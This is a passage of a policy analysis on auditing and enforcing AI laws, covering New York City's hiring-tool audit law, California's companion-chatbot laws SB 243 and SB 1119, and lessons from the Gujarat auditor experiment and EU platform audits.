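Only nine of 386 published impact ratios fell below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test. Some of those auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down an audit with two groups below 0.8 before the students began their search. Selective publication is the most likely explanation, though none of this proves that employers hid bad results.

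The study's sample favoured employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices sent only to applicants. The study also took place within months of the law taking effect. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* describes an early search that found published results from only five companies, whereas by November 2024 researchers had collected 116 audits. More employers were evidently publishing by then, but it is impossible to say how well the law was working without knowing how many employers were required to publish.

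The law did lead some employers to stop using automated tools. One told the researchers that it used them elsewhere but no longer did for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that some employers had avoided the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Dropping the tools removes whatever bias the software had, but recruiters may be just as biased, and the law does not require anyone to audit them.

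### How the city enforced the law

The city assigned enforcement to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which mostly waited for complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement system "ineffective". The department received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline (2026).

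The complaints system helps to explain the low number. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75 per cent never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a perfect helpline would probably have received few calls, because candidates often don't know that software has scored them and can't tell whether the law covers it.

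The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. The review did not cover employers that had ignored the law, because all 32 companies had published something.

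In June 2025 the commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department took an "education-first approach". It could have consulted the city's technology office about possible violations, but the Comptroller found that it had not.

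*Null Compliance* says the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found the law allowed proactive enforcement and the department rarely used it. After the audit, the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate and better handling of complaints. But it declined to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, to study why complaints were so rare, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified.

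Enforcement may now become tougher. The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran the FTC bureau responsible for Facebook's privacy order. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new research division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. A bill introduced in May 2026 would also create a city office to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement.

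### Two kinds of failure

The order named Facebook, so the company could not claim to be exempt. Facebook had a programme, its assessor, PwC, reported on schedule, and the FTC could read every report. The weakness was that PwC examined whether Facebook had controls and followed them, while the harm came from what an outside developer did with the data. In New York City, auditors measured something much closer to the harm, but employers could avoid the audit or withhold the result, and hardly anyone checked whether they had.

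A companion law could fail in either way. If an assessor only confirms that an operator has a crisis protocol, trains its staff and holds an annual review, the report may be accurate even though the operator's filter misses most users in danger. Requiring the assessor to measure the detection rate would address that problem. But if the operator can publish a rate of 20 per cent without consequence, or decide that its product isn't a companion, users may be no safer.

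Access to records won't solve the problem unless the regulator has people who can interpret them. Colorado's draft rules would let the attorney general demand an operator's data, which is more than New York City's department had from most employers. But the 32 companies' audits were already public, and the department still found only one problem where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17.

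## California's SB 243: published protocols and counts of crisis referrals

New York City left enforcement of its hiring law to a single department, which mostly waited for complaints. California's AI companion law, SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives more people a chance to notice a bad product. Operators must publish their safety protocols, a state office will post their yearly counts of crisis referrals online, and an injured user can sue without waiting for a public official to act.

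### What SB 243 adds to a protocol duty

Like New York's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars operators from offering a companion chatbot without a safety protocol that includes a crisis referral. But California's duty mainly concerns the chatbot's output, because the protocol must prevent it from producing suicide or self-harm content. To make the referral, an operator's system also has to detect the user's distress.

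The operator must publish "details on the protocol" on its website, though the law doesn't specify which details. From 1 July 2027 it must also report each year to the state health department's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must describe the operator's protocols and state how many crisis referral notices it issued in the previous calendar year. The first reports will therefore cover 2026, which is nearly over.

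Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and damages of $1,000 per violation or the actual loss, whichever is greater. National Law Review's *WHEN AI FEELS HUMAN* (2026) contrasts this with earlier bot disclosure laws, which included no private right of action.

SB 243 also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The legislature did not define this phrase, whereas Colorado's draft rules name two questionnaires as examples. Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, knows of no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated method for predicting suicidal intent outside strict clinical settings.

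California's clause is also odd because nothing in the yearly report measures suicidal ideation. The clause would have better suited an earlier version of the bill. The California Legislature's analysis of that version says operators would have had to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot brought up the subject, and to undergo regular independent audits. A later analysis shows that a count of referrals had replaced both figures by September 2025, and the final act does not require audits. The count of times the chatbot raised suicide would have been the only number in the report about the chatbot's own behavior.

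Under the statute, the report "shall include only" the listed items, so the Office cannot ask for a detection rate, a false alarm rate or even the number of users.

### Amendments in 2026

The main change to SB 243 so far is SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026 (text in GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The new law keeps SB 243's protocol and publication duties for users of all ages and leaves the yearly report and the right to sue unchanged. It deletes the three duties that applied when an operator knew a user was a minor: telling the user that the chatbot is an AI, suggesting a break every three hours, and taking reasonable measures against sexual content. It replaces them with much more detailed duties, including risk assessments and, later, independent audits.

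*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new obligations start on 1 July. The deletion is not delayed, so for six months California's companion laws will apparently not require break reminders or measures against sexual content for minors. This gap was probably an oversight.

Two other bills affect the same chapter of the state's code. SB 867 imposes a ban until 2031 on toys that contain a companion chatbot, according to CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026). SB 300 would amend the section on protocols again, and LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2026) lists it in the Assembly Appropriations Committee in July.

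A bill that did not advance would have required operators to report more than SB 243 does. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), operators would have had to record every "credible crisis expression" they detected and report those records to the Office each year from 2028. If a user made a second such statement within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop conversing until a human moderator had reviewed the case. Operators would also have reported how long each pause lasted and how they responded. The bill passed the Assembly, but its author cancelled three Senate committee hearings in June 2026. The reports would still have left out any crises that operators failed to detect.

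### What operators publish

The published protocols range from a few sentences to a few pages. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has one of the longer ones. When automated systems detect signs that a user may be thinking about suicide or self-harm, Claude's app displays a banner directing the user to crisis services in their region. The banner is also meant to appear when someone asks how to help another person in distress, or is working with fiction that centres on suicide. Anthropic describes its methods as evidence-based and cites in-house expertise, outside consultation and industry good practice, but names no study or clinical instrument in the protocol.

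Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) covers Pi, a chatbot, and cites the California statute. When Pi detects suicidal content, it is supposed to acknowledge the user's distress and refer them to local crisis services, and it may pause the conversation. Inflection also runs its own safety benchmarks but does not give the results.

The protocol for CHAI, an app where users talk to AI characters, takes up two short paragraphs of CHAI's *Safety Center*. The app scans every user message in real time for self-harm content. If it finds any, it either refuses to reply or substitutes a safer answer. A user who expresses an intention to self-harm gets a notice about crisis services. CHAI does not explain how the scan works.

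Smaller operators follow the statute closely. MatchWell, whose service has "digital twins", promises in its *Safety Protocols* to block replies and show crisis numbers when it detects signs of self-harm, and to file the yearly reports from July 2027. flrt ai's *Safety & Crisis Support* refers to "layered safety classifiers" designed to align with SB 243. A short Replika help page tells users in crisis to leave the app and call emergency services, but it isn't labelled as a protocol under the law.

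These documents explain what should happen in a crisis but are much less useful for choosing between products. The protocols from Anthropic, Inflection and CHAI contain no detection rate, false alarm rate or test score, although Anthropic's links to a separate post about its evaluations. A parent comparing them would learn that all three companies look for signs of danger and respond with a referral, which the law already requires.

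An outsider could test some of the promises with an ordinary account. If a tester writes a short story with Claude about a character's suicide and no banner appears, the system has not followed the protocol. But most of the promises apply only after the system detects a risk, so Inflection has not broken its own protocol when Pi misses a user in danger. CHAI's protocol is stricter. It promises a notice when a user "expresses self-harm intent", so a single plain statement of intent that produced no notice would contradict it.

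Outsiders can't check a claim such as Anthropic's that it regularly evaluates its detection systems. If an operator stated which filter version and test conversations it used and what score the filter got, a university laboratory could repeat the test. SB 243 doesn't require this information, though "details on the protocol" is vague enough that a court could conceivably interpret the phrase as requiring some of it.

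### Suing over a missing or poor protocol

A plaintiff under SB 243 must show a violation, an injury and a causal link between them. The link is easiest to argue when the operator had no protocol. The law then forbids the chatbot from engaging with anyone, so the harmful conversation would not have happened if the operator had obeyed. Few operators will take this risk, since a protocol as short as CHAI's takes little time to write.

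A poor protocol is harder to challenge in court because the statute sets no standard of quality. A plaintiff's best evidence would be a saved conversation in which the user plainly expressed suicidal thoughts and the chatbot gave no referral. The plaintiff could plausibly argue that each missing referral violates the statute. The operator could also plausibly reply that the statute requires it to maintain a protocol, that it did so, and that no filter catches everyone.

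The plaintiff could also demand the research behind the filter. An operator that had no such research would have trouble showing that its methods were "evidence-based", but the plaintiff would still have to connect that failure to an injury.

"Injury in fact" is a legal term for a real harm to the particular person who sues, rather than a general grievance. Medical costs after an episode of self-harm would qualify. It would be difficult to prove that the missing referral caused them, because nobody can know whether the user would have called the crisis line. An operator could point out that some people in distress don't want to be referred to a human service and prefer to keep talking to the AI, a problem that companies report in Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*. A plaintiff whose chatbot encouraged self-harm has a stronger case, because preventing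 such messages is the protocol's main purpose and the messages are in the record.

Failure to publish a protocol would be the easiest violation to prove but probably the hardest to connect to an injury. A subscriber might at least claim a financial loss, arguing that they would not have paid for the service had they known it had no published protocol.

What counts as one violation is also unsettled. If each missed referral counts, an operator that failed to refer 900 injured users in a week would owe them at least $900,000, while New York could seek $105,000 for the same seven days. But each user would have to prove that the missed referral caused an injury. The more practical benefit of the private right of action may be that plaintiffs can obtain the operator's internal test results through the court, since neither the published protocol nor the yearly report has to include them.

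At least one plaintiff has invoked the new law, though over a different harm. Focal News' *Bay Area Mother Sues Google and PolyBuzz Developer* (2026) reported on 4 December that a mother had sued Google and the maker of PolyBuzz, a role-playing app, for emotional distress. She alleges that her nine-year-old daughter could access sexually explicit role-play without any age check. If the claim relies on SB 243's rule about sexual content, the lack of an age check could help the defence, because that rule protects only users the operator *knows* are minors. Adam's Law removes this advantage by requiring operators to determine users' ages or treat everyone as a child.

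### Why a referral count does not measure safety

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, so this is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05 per cent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It cautioned that both figures could change substantially as its methods improved.

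Suppose two services each have a million weekly users, of whom 1,500 (0.15 per cent) are in danger. Service A has a good filter and Service B has a bad one.

| In one week | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 40% |
| False alarm rate | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Users in danger who get a referral | 1,350 | 600 |
| Other users who get a referral | about 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| Total referrals | about 2,350 | about 3,600 |
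| Users in danger who get none | 150 | 900 |

Service B misses six times as many people in danger but reports about 50 per cent more referrals. Its higher count does not mean that it takes the problem more seriously or that its users are more troubled, though a reader of the state's website might well conclude either.

The false alarms cause this. Let N be the number of users, D the number in danger, s the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. If each flagged user gets one referral, the number of referrals is

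R = sD + f(N − D).

N − D is more than 600 times D here, so raising f by a tenth of a percentage point adds about 1,000 referrals, while raising s by ten percentage points adds only 150. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Very different filters can also produce the same value of R. Service A's 2,350 referrals could equally have come from a filter that detected only 20 per cent of the people in danger and had a false alarm rate of 0.205 per cent. California's Office will have even less information than in this example, because it will not receive N.

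The counts will be even harder to compare because operators will count different things. Operators must report the number of times they issued a notice, so one person who sees the banner eight times in an evening may add eight to the total. The statute doesn't specify whether to include users outside California. The law firm Bass Berry advises operators to adopt standard definitions of "referral", but each company will presumably choose its own. Anthropic's banner is meant to appear for novelists and worried friends as well as for people in danger. This is sensible, but it will make Claude's count higher than that of an otherwise identical product that shows the notice only to users who express intent themselves.

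Improving a filter can change the count too. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that its classifier sometimes underestimated the severity of content and that it was adjusting the thresholds. If Service A made a similar adjustment, its detection rate might rise to 95 per cent and its false alarm rate to 0.5 per cent. Weekly referrals would then rise from 2,350 to about 6,400, although only 75 more people in danger would get help.

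The count has some value, because a popular companion app that reported only a few dozen referrals in a year would almost certainly have a broken or missing filter. The California Department of Public Health expects the reports to show how often companion platforms give suicide-prevention guidance. That is a fair description, but frequent guidance does not show that a platform is safe or dangerous.

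### Figures that would be more useful

The most useful addition would be each product's detection rate and false alarm rate on a test that every operator runs. Clinicians could write conversations in which a user is in danger, some with plain statements and others with hints, role-play or a gradual decline over several days. They would also write ordinary conversations that resemble these, such as a student discussing *Hamlet* or a widow describing her grief.

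The test needs many more ordinary conversations than conversations involving danger. With 400 conversations involving danger, it would usually measure a true detection rate of 90 per cent to within about three percentage points. But in 1,000 ordinary conversations, filters with false alarm rates of 0.1 and 0.3 per cent would be expected to produce one and three false alarms, a difference that chance could easily reverse. In 20,000 conversations, they would be expected to produce 20 and 60, a difference that chance is very unlikely to reverse. Software can generate variations on the clinicians' scripts and run them, so the larger set need not be expensive, though people should check a sample of the variations.

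A shared test would also make scores easier to interpret. OpenAI reported that its model behaved as desired in 91 per cent of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. ABC7 News reported this as an admission that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9 per cent of the time. But OpenAI had chosen the conversations because they were likely to cause failures, and it warned that the error rates did not represent ordinary use. Another company could write easier questions, score 99 per cent on them and appear safer.

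Operators should also report what the chatbot does after the referral, which the count leaves out. Clinicians could grade the next ten replies in the test conversations, and operators could report the share rated acceptable. Clinicians will sometimes disagree, as OpenAI's experts did when they reached the same verdict on a response 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so a difference of a few points between two products would mean little.

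Repeat crises are harder to interpret. An operator could report the share of referred users who showed signs of danger again within 30 days. A high share might mean that the referrals don't help, or that people in long-term distress trust the service enough to come back. The figure would also miss later crises among users who had left the service. It could help an investigator decide where to look, but it would be a poor basis for penalties.

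The fourth addition is a measure of use: how many people in California used the service, how much they used it and how many different people received a referral. With the number of users and the results of the common test, the referral count finally becomes informative, because the earlier equation can be solved for the number of users in danger:

D = (R − fN) / (s − f).

For Service B this gives (3,596 − 3,000) / (0.4 − 0.003), or about 1,500, which is correct. But the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false alarm rate. If B's rate with real users were 0.25 per cent instead of the 0.3 per cent measured in the test, the correct answer would be about 2,750. Regulators could use such estimates to see whether an operator's users are unusually vulnerable, but not to rank operators whose results are close.

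The Office cannot request any of these figures while the statute limits the report to the listed items. The limit applies only to the report, so operators may publish the figures voluntarily, but an operator with a low detection rate, such as 40 per cent, is unlikely to do so.

### Privacy, and the incentive to improve the number

The common test poses almost no privacy risk because its users are fictional, but counting repeat crises requires the operator to keep a record that a particular account was in crisis. Hanson points out that an inference about someone's mental state can be protected health data under laws in Washington and Connecticut. People who use AI for mental health support may also refuse or withdraw consent where the law lets them, and developers would then lose data about the users it is most important for their filters to recognise.

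The records can also be used against the people they describe. Daily Journal's *California's companion-chatbot law may be creating discoverable records in family law cases* (2026) raises the possibility of crisis records surfacing in family disputes. A father fighting for custody might ask for the mother's chatbot history, and a user who knew this might stop confiding in chatbots or people. SB 243 keeps names and other identifiers out of the yearly report but does not limit how long operators may keep the underlying records. A rule could let operators link a user's crises for 30 days and then require them to keep only totals. The state could also withhold very small counts, because if a service with a few dozen users reported a single referral, a friend could guess whose it was.

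Publishing any number also gives operators a reason to influence it. OpenAI voluntarily released its estimates, which led to a headline about a million people discussing suicide with ChatGPT every week. Other operators may conclude that a low count is safer for their reputation. If Service A made its filter less sensitive to lower its count, its detection rate might fall to 60 per cent and its false alarm rate to 0.02 per cent. It would then report about 1,100 referrals a week, less than half as many as before, and 450 more people in danger would receive no referral.

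An operator worried about lawsuits has the opposite incentive, to make too many referrals. It can include a crisis hotline number in its reply to every sad message, and users may learn to ignore the number.

Requiring both rates makes these tactics visible, because a less sensitive filter would score worse on detection and an indiscriminate one would produce more false alarms. Operators could still train their filters to recognise the test, so the state would have to keep the test conversations secret, replace them regularly and occasionally compare the scores with a sample of real conversations, including ones the filter had not flagged. Someone would then have to read private messages from people who did not know they were part of a safety check, so the sample should be small and the readers should not be able to see who wrote them.

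## California's 2026 child-safety law and the independence of auditors

California cannot tell from SB 243's referral counts whether an operator's protocol works. It has now added a much fuller process for children through Adam's Law (SB 1119), named after Adam Raine, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The law requires operators to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, reduce those risks and undergo independent audits. The assessments begin in July 2027, and the first audits are due by 1 January 2029.

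Of the state companion laws, California's comes closest to a full plan-do-check-act cycle. But an auditor hired by the operator does much of the checking, as PwC did for Facebook. Economists working in India have compared audits of polluting factories that hire their own auditors with audits of factories that can't, and California has adopted none of the changes they tested.

### Assessing and reducing the risks

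Most of the law's duties apply only to operators that let people under 18 use their chatbots. An operator can learn a user's age bracket from a signal sent by the device's operating system or app store. If there is no signal, as often happens in a web browser, the operator needs another method. Eichen and Leong note that the attorney general's proposed rules on age checks do not let operators rely on simply asking users how old they are. An operator can also skip the age check and treat every user as a child.

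Before releasing a new chatbot, or an update that materially changes an existing one, the operator must write a risk assessment. Under the enacted text on GovBuddy, it must cover physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The operator must also summarise its evaluation results, outline its methods and cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify not running other tests. This is useful because a general benchmark may not include a case in which a teenager voices despair through a fictional character.

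The law sets no minimum result. An operator whose chatbot responded badly in 30 of 100 test conversations could report that figure and satisfy the assessment duty. It would then have to take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risk. But that duty covers only risks the operator has identified, so the operator has a reason not to look for them, as Coglianese and Lazer described.

The bill's June draft would have required operators to repeat the assessment every year and to consider data from actual use and differences in risk between age groups (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, 2026). The final law omits these requirements, so an operator can complete its assessment without reading any real conversations. A test before release could easily miss dependence, which may take weeks to develop.

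The law also contains prescriptive rules. By default, a child can chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. If the operator determines that a child is in imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a linked parent, unless that would endanger the child, or offer a direct connection to a crisis line. These rules give an auditor something definite to check, such as whether a session ends after an hour.

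### Who audits, and who sees the report

The legislature wrote two versions of the audit section and made the choice between them depend on another bill, AB 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors. Newsom signed AB 1405 a day before Adam's Law, along with a bill on organisations that verify AI systems, according to CIO Dive. The version written to accompany AB 1405 should therefore apply. It leaves to AB 1405 several matters that the other version covered itself. The other version had its own rules on auditors' independence, banned fees that depended on the result, and required the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury.

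The text of *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires registered auditors to be competent and independent of the company they audit. They may not evaluate systems they helped to build, and individual auditors may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An auditing firm may not assign anyone who held a relevant post at the company in the previous 12 months. However, "reasonable compensation" from the company does not by itself count as a conflict of interest. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards.

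An operator could apparently complete its first audit in 2028 with an auditor not bound by AB 1405's independence rules. Those rules apply to registered auditors, and the state doesn't have to open the registry until 1 January 2029. AB 1405 bans unregistered auditors only from that date, which is also the deadline for existing operators to complete their first audits. Adam's Law would still require an "independent third-party auditor", but it doesn't define "independent".

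Until 2032 the law exempts operators from audits if their gross revenue in the previous year was below $500 million. This spares start-ups an expense, but it probably also exempts most specialised companion apps. An operator that treats every user as a child might also claim to be exempt from the audit and risk-assessment duties. Those duties apply to operators that allow children "once age has been determined", and this operator determines nobody's age. Few companies would do this, because adults would start with a child's time limits.

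The operator chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor reports whether the operator has established and followed policies that comply with the law. The report also describes the operator's safeguards and the tests of how well they work, but the auditor doesn't have to run any tests. The law guarantees access to the necessary documents but does not mention access to the working chatbot or to users' conversations. The operator may require the auditor to read the documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking. But AB 1405 requires auditors to report any material gaps in their access.

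Few people will see the full audit report. Within 30 business days, the operator must send the attorney general a summary, which a company officer confirms is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. Within 90 days, it must post a "high-level" summary online. The attorney general can obtain the full report only "for cause", possibly with redactions, and must keep it confidential. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, promised audits "with findings submitted to the California Attorney General", but the attorney general routinely receives only the company's own account of the findings. That account may omit the evidence that would justify asking for the full report.

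A bad audit has no automatic consequence, so the operator doesn't have to withdraw the chatbot or fix the problem by a deadline. The attorney general can use the report in a lawsuit, and public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 2,000 children could cost $10 million. A family can sue if a child suffers actual harm because the operator failed to provide safeguards such as the crisis protocol or time limits, but not over a missing risk assessment or audit.

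### How the audit duty shrank

OpenAI, which will have to pay for these audits, helped put them on the agenda. Early in 2026 it joined Common Sense Media in proposing a ballot measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), that would have required independent audits, with the reports sent to the state. Child-safety and civil-society groups objected to its contents and to OpenAI's role in writing it, and the sponsors halted the campaign. Legislators then built on the measure's framework in SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill. They moved the Assembly bill to the inactive file on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026).

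The June draft of SB 1119 had a much stronger audit system. The attorney general would have set standards for auditors, received a report on every operator each year and published an annual review. Researchers could have applied for anonymised audit data.

Industry groups opposed the audit requirement. A coalition that signed the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called the bill an important step in April but opposed it unless it was amended. By July it was arguing that audits under European law were expensive and led to a continuous loop of auditing. TechNet, another trade group, pointed out that legislators had already removed an audit requirement from SB 243 and said outside audits would not necessarily make products safer than strong internal evaluation. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, objected to the cost.

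The Chamber also opposed AB 1405 because AI auditing lacked objective standards and a professional framework for judging auditors, Citizen Portal reported. The objection is reasonable because two auditors using different tests could reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot. State standards might have addressed it, but in *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the Senate Committee on Appropriations expected significant one-off costs for writing the regulations and major annual costs for the public review. The final law requires neither the regulations nor the review, so it doesn't solve the problem the Chamber identified.

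The largest changes came in the last two weeks. The bill digests on CalMatters (2026) and the dates in LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) show that on 17 August legislators dropped the attorney general's annual review and added a duty to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an "unreasonable risk" of harm to a minor. That duty was the closest the bill came to a general outcome standard. Legislators removed the duty on 28 August, along with punitive damages and the requirement that auditors send their reports to the attorney general. The Assembly passed the bill three days later by 64 votes to 4.

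Child-safety groups had wanted a stronger law. Parent Collective and the Children's Advocacy Institute asked for elements of a New York bill, and a teachers' union wanted a ban on simulated intimacy and friendship. The law gave them part of what they wanted by requiring operators to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from expressing romantic interest in children or encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support. Outside scrutiny weakened as the bill progressed, though not every supporter wanted frequent audits. Oakland Privacy had suggested auditing every two years.

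### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat requires yearly environmental audits of plants with high potential to pollute. Under the normal system, a plant chose a state-approved auditor, negotiated a fee and paid it directly. The auditor measured the plant's air and water pollution for a report to the state regulator. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the customer.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. For two years they worked with the regulator on 473 plants. They chose about half at random to stay in the normal system and moved the rest to a system with four changes:

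- Each plant received an auditor at random and could not choose its own.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the plant could not withhold payment.
- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the technicians.

Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates in the air, but independent measurements found that 59 per cent did. Most of the plants reported as compliant were therefore over the limit. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below it.

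Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Firms that audited plants in both groups at the same time reported more honestly under the new system. This suggests that the false readings came from the auditors' incentives and not from a lack of skill.

The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would move a plant from the middle of the range to a point where about 58 per cent of plants polluted more. The reductions were concentrated among the worst polluters, which risked the most from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

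Because the researchers assigned plants at random, this is stronger evidence than the comparisons between US states with and without planning laws. It doesn't show how much each change contributed, since the plants received them all together. The effect on pollution also depended on legal limits and a regulator that could punish violations. An honest report on a companion chatbot might achieve less in California, which sets no limit for most of the harms an operator must assess. An auditor there also has more room for judgement than one reading a pollution meter, which could make it easier to favour the client.

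### California's rules compared with Gujarat's

California has not adopted random assignment, although AB 1405's registry would make it fairly simple. The state could draw an auditor at random from those on the registry with the right expertise and no conflict of interest, so the operator could no longer choose a lenient one.

The operator also pays the auditor directly. A fee that depended on the result would probably breach AB 1405's independence rules, even though legislators dropped an explicit ban on such fees. An auditor's hope of being hired again is harder to regulate. The revenue threshold worsens this problem because few operators will need an audit before 2032, so an auditor could come to depend on one or two of them. Paying auditors from a central fund would help only if operators also could no longer choose their auditors, since an auditor could otherwise still try to please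 them.

Nobody has to re-check an audit in California. People can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can investigate and remove the auditor from the registry, but it doesn't have to examine a random sample. Suppose a false report would win an auditor another contract worth V, and being caught would cost the auditor L. If p is the chance of being caught, honesty pays when

pL > V.

If the contract is worth $300,000 and removal from the registry would cost the auditor $3 million, the chance of being caught has to exceed 10 per cent to deter a false report. Re-checking one audit in five would be enough if the re-checks reliably exposed false reports. If the state relies on complaints and catches one false report in 100, the expected penalty is $30,000.

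Chatbots are in some ways easier to re-check than factories. A second team could run the auditor's test conversations on the same version of the chatbot, if the operator had kept it. Because replies vary between runs, the team would have to compare failure rates over many runs.

Rewarding auditors for accuracy would be the hardest Gujarat change for California to copy. In Gujarat, two people could measure the same chimney and compare the numbers, but a California auditor may produce a report that mostly describes policies. The state would first have to require a measurement, such as the detection rate on a common set of conversations. It could then pay auditors more when their results matched an independent re-check.

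### Audits of large platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. As in California, the company chooses and pays its auditor. But the auditor has a right of access to relevant data and the company's premises, and the company must publish the audit report, with some redactions. If the result is not fully positive, the company must also explain how it will act on each recommendation or why it will not.

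Companies published the first reports in late 2024. Auditors could verify specific procedures, such as whether users could appeal the removal of a post or whether an advertising archive held the required information. Broader duties were harder to audit, because the act does not specify how much a platform must do to reduce a risk to children. Auditors often used the company's own definitions and benchmarks. Some declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, which left some of the most disputed questions unanswered.

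These practices make it hard to judge progress from one audit to the next. Under the EU's audit rules, a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fixed nine failures out of ten would still receive a negative opinion. The number of negative conclusions can also fall because a company changed its benchmark or because the auditor stopped giving an opinion after the Commission opened an investigation. A fair comparison would need the same tests in both years. California will face this problem too, and its public summaries may lack the detail outsiders need to notice it.

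The European Commission opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023, before any company had published an audit under the act. Two years later, it fined X €120 million over its verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. California's attorney general, who routinely sees only the operators' summaries, would also have to investigate without waiting for auditors to find violations.

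### The risk of a First Amendment challenge

California has already lost a case over a similar duty. A 2022 law on online services for children required businesses to assess, among other things, whether a service's design could expose children to harmful or potentially harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the risks before children used the service. The technology trade group NetChoice sued, and in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court upheld an order blocking this requirement.

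The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The court found that the law forced businesses to give the state their opinions on what content might harm children and pressed them into censoring content on the state's behalf. The judges therefore applied strict scrutiny, which a law survives only if it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. They thought the state had less restrictive options, such as educating families and encouraging companies to offer voluntary filters. But they suggested that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be constitutional.

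Adam's Law reduces this danger in several ways. Most of the harms it lists follow established legal categories, as even the Chamber's coalition acknowledged. Under the final text, operators have to summarise evaluations, whereas under the June draft they would have had to assess how likely each harm was. They also don't routinely have to send their risk assessments to the state. However, a companion chatbot usually causes psychological harm through what it says, so an operator could argue that the law still requires it to give an opinion on which words hurt children and then suppress those words.

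Legislative staff defended the bill mainly by arguing that the Constitution does not protect text that an AI system generates on its own. The Assembly committee's analysis cites a Florida judge who rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence in the case over Sewell Setzer's death. This argument could help defend the limits on what chatbots tell children. It doesn't resolve the objection to the risk assessment, because that is the company's own statement, which its staff would write. The analysis's First Amendment section does not discuss *NetChoice v. Bonta*.

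A duty to report test results would probably be easier to defend than a duty to predict harm. A result such as a chatbot missing 12 of 200 simulated users in danger is a fact about the product, although someone has to decide which conversations to include in the test.

Nobody appears to have challenged Adam's Law in court as of early December 2026, but technology companies are contesting other California online safety laws. NetChoice is trying to stop a requirement for mental-health warnings on social media (Law360, *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*). Meta, TikTok and Google have sued over a ban on addictive social media features for children (Lecher, 2026, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*). Large operators may be more willing to accept Adam's Law. Companies generally prefer all their competitors to face the same requirements, according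 to the lawyer Kandi Parsons (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children’s Online Safety Bills Into Law*).

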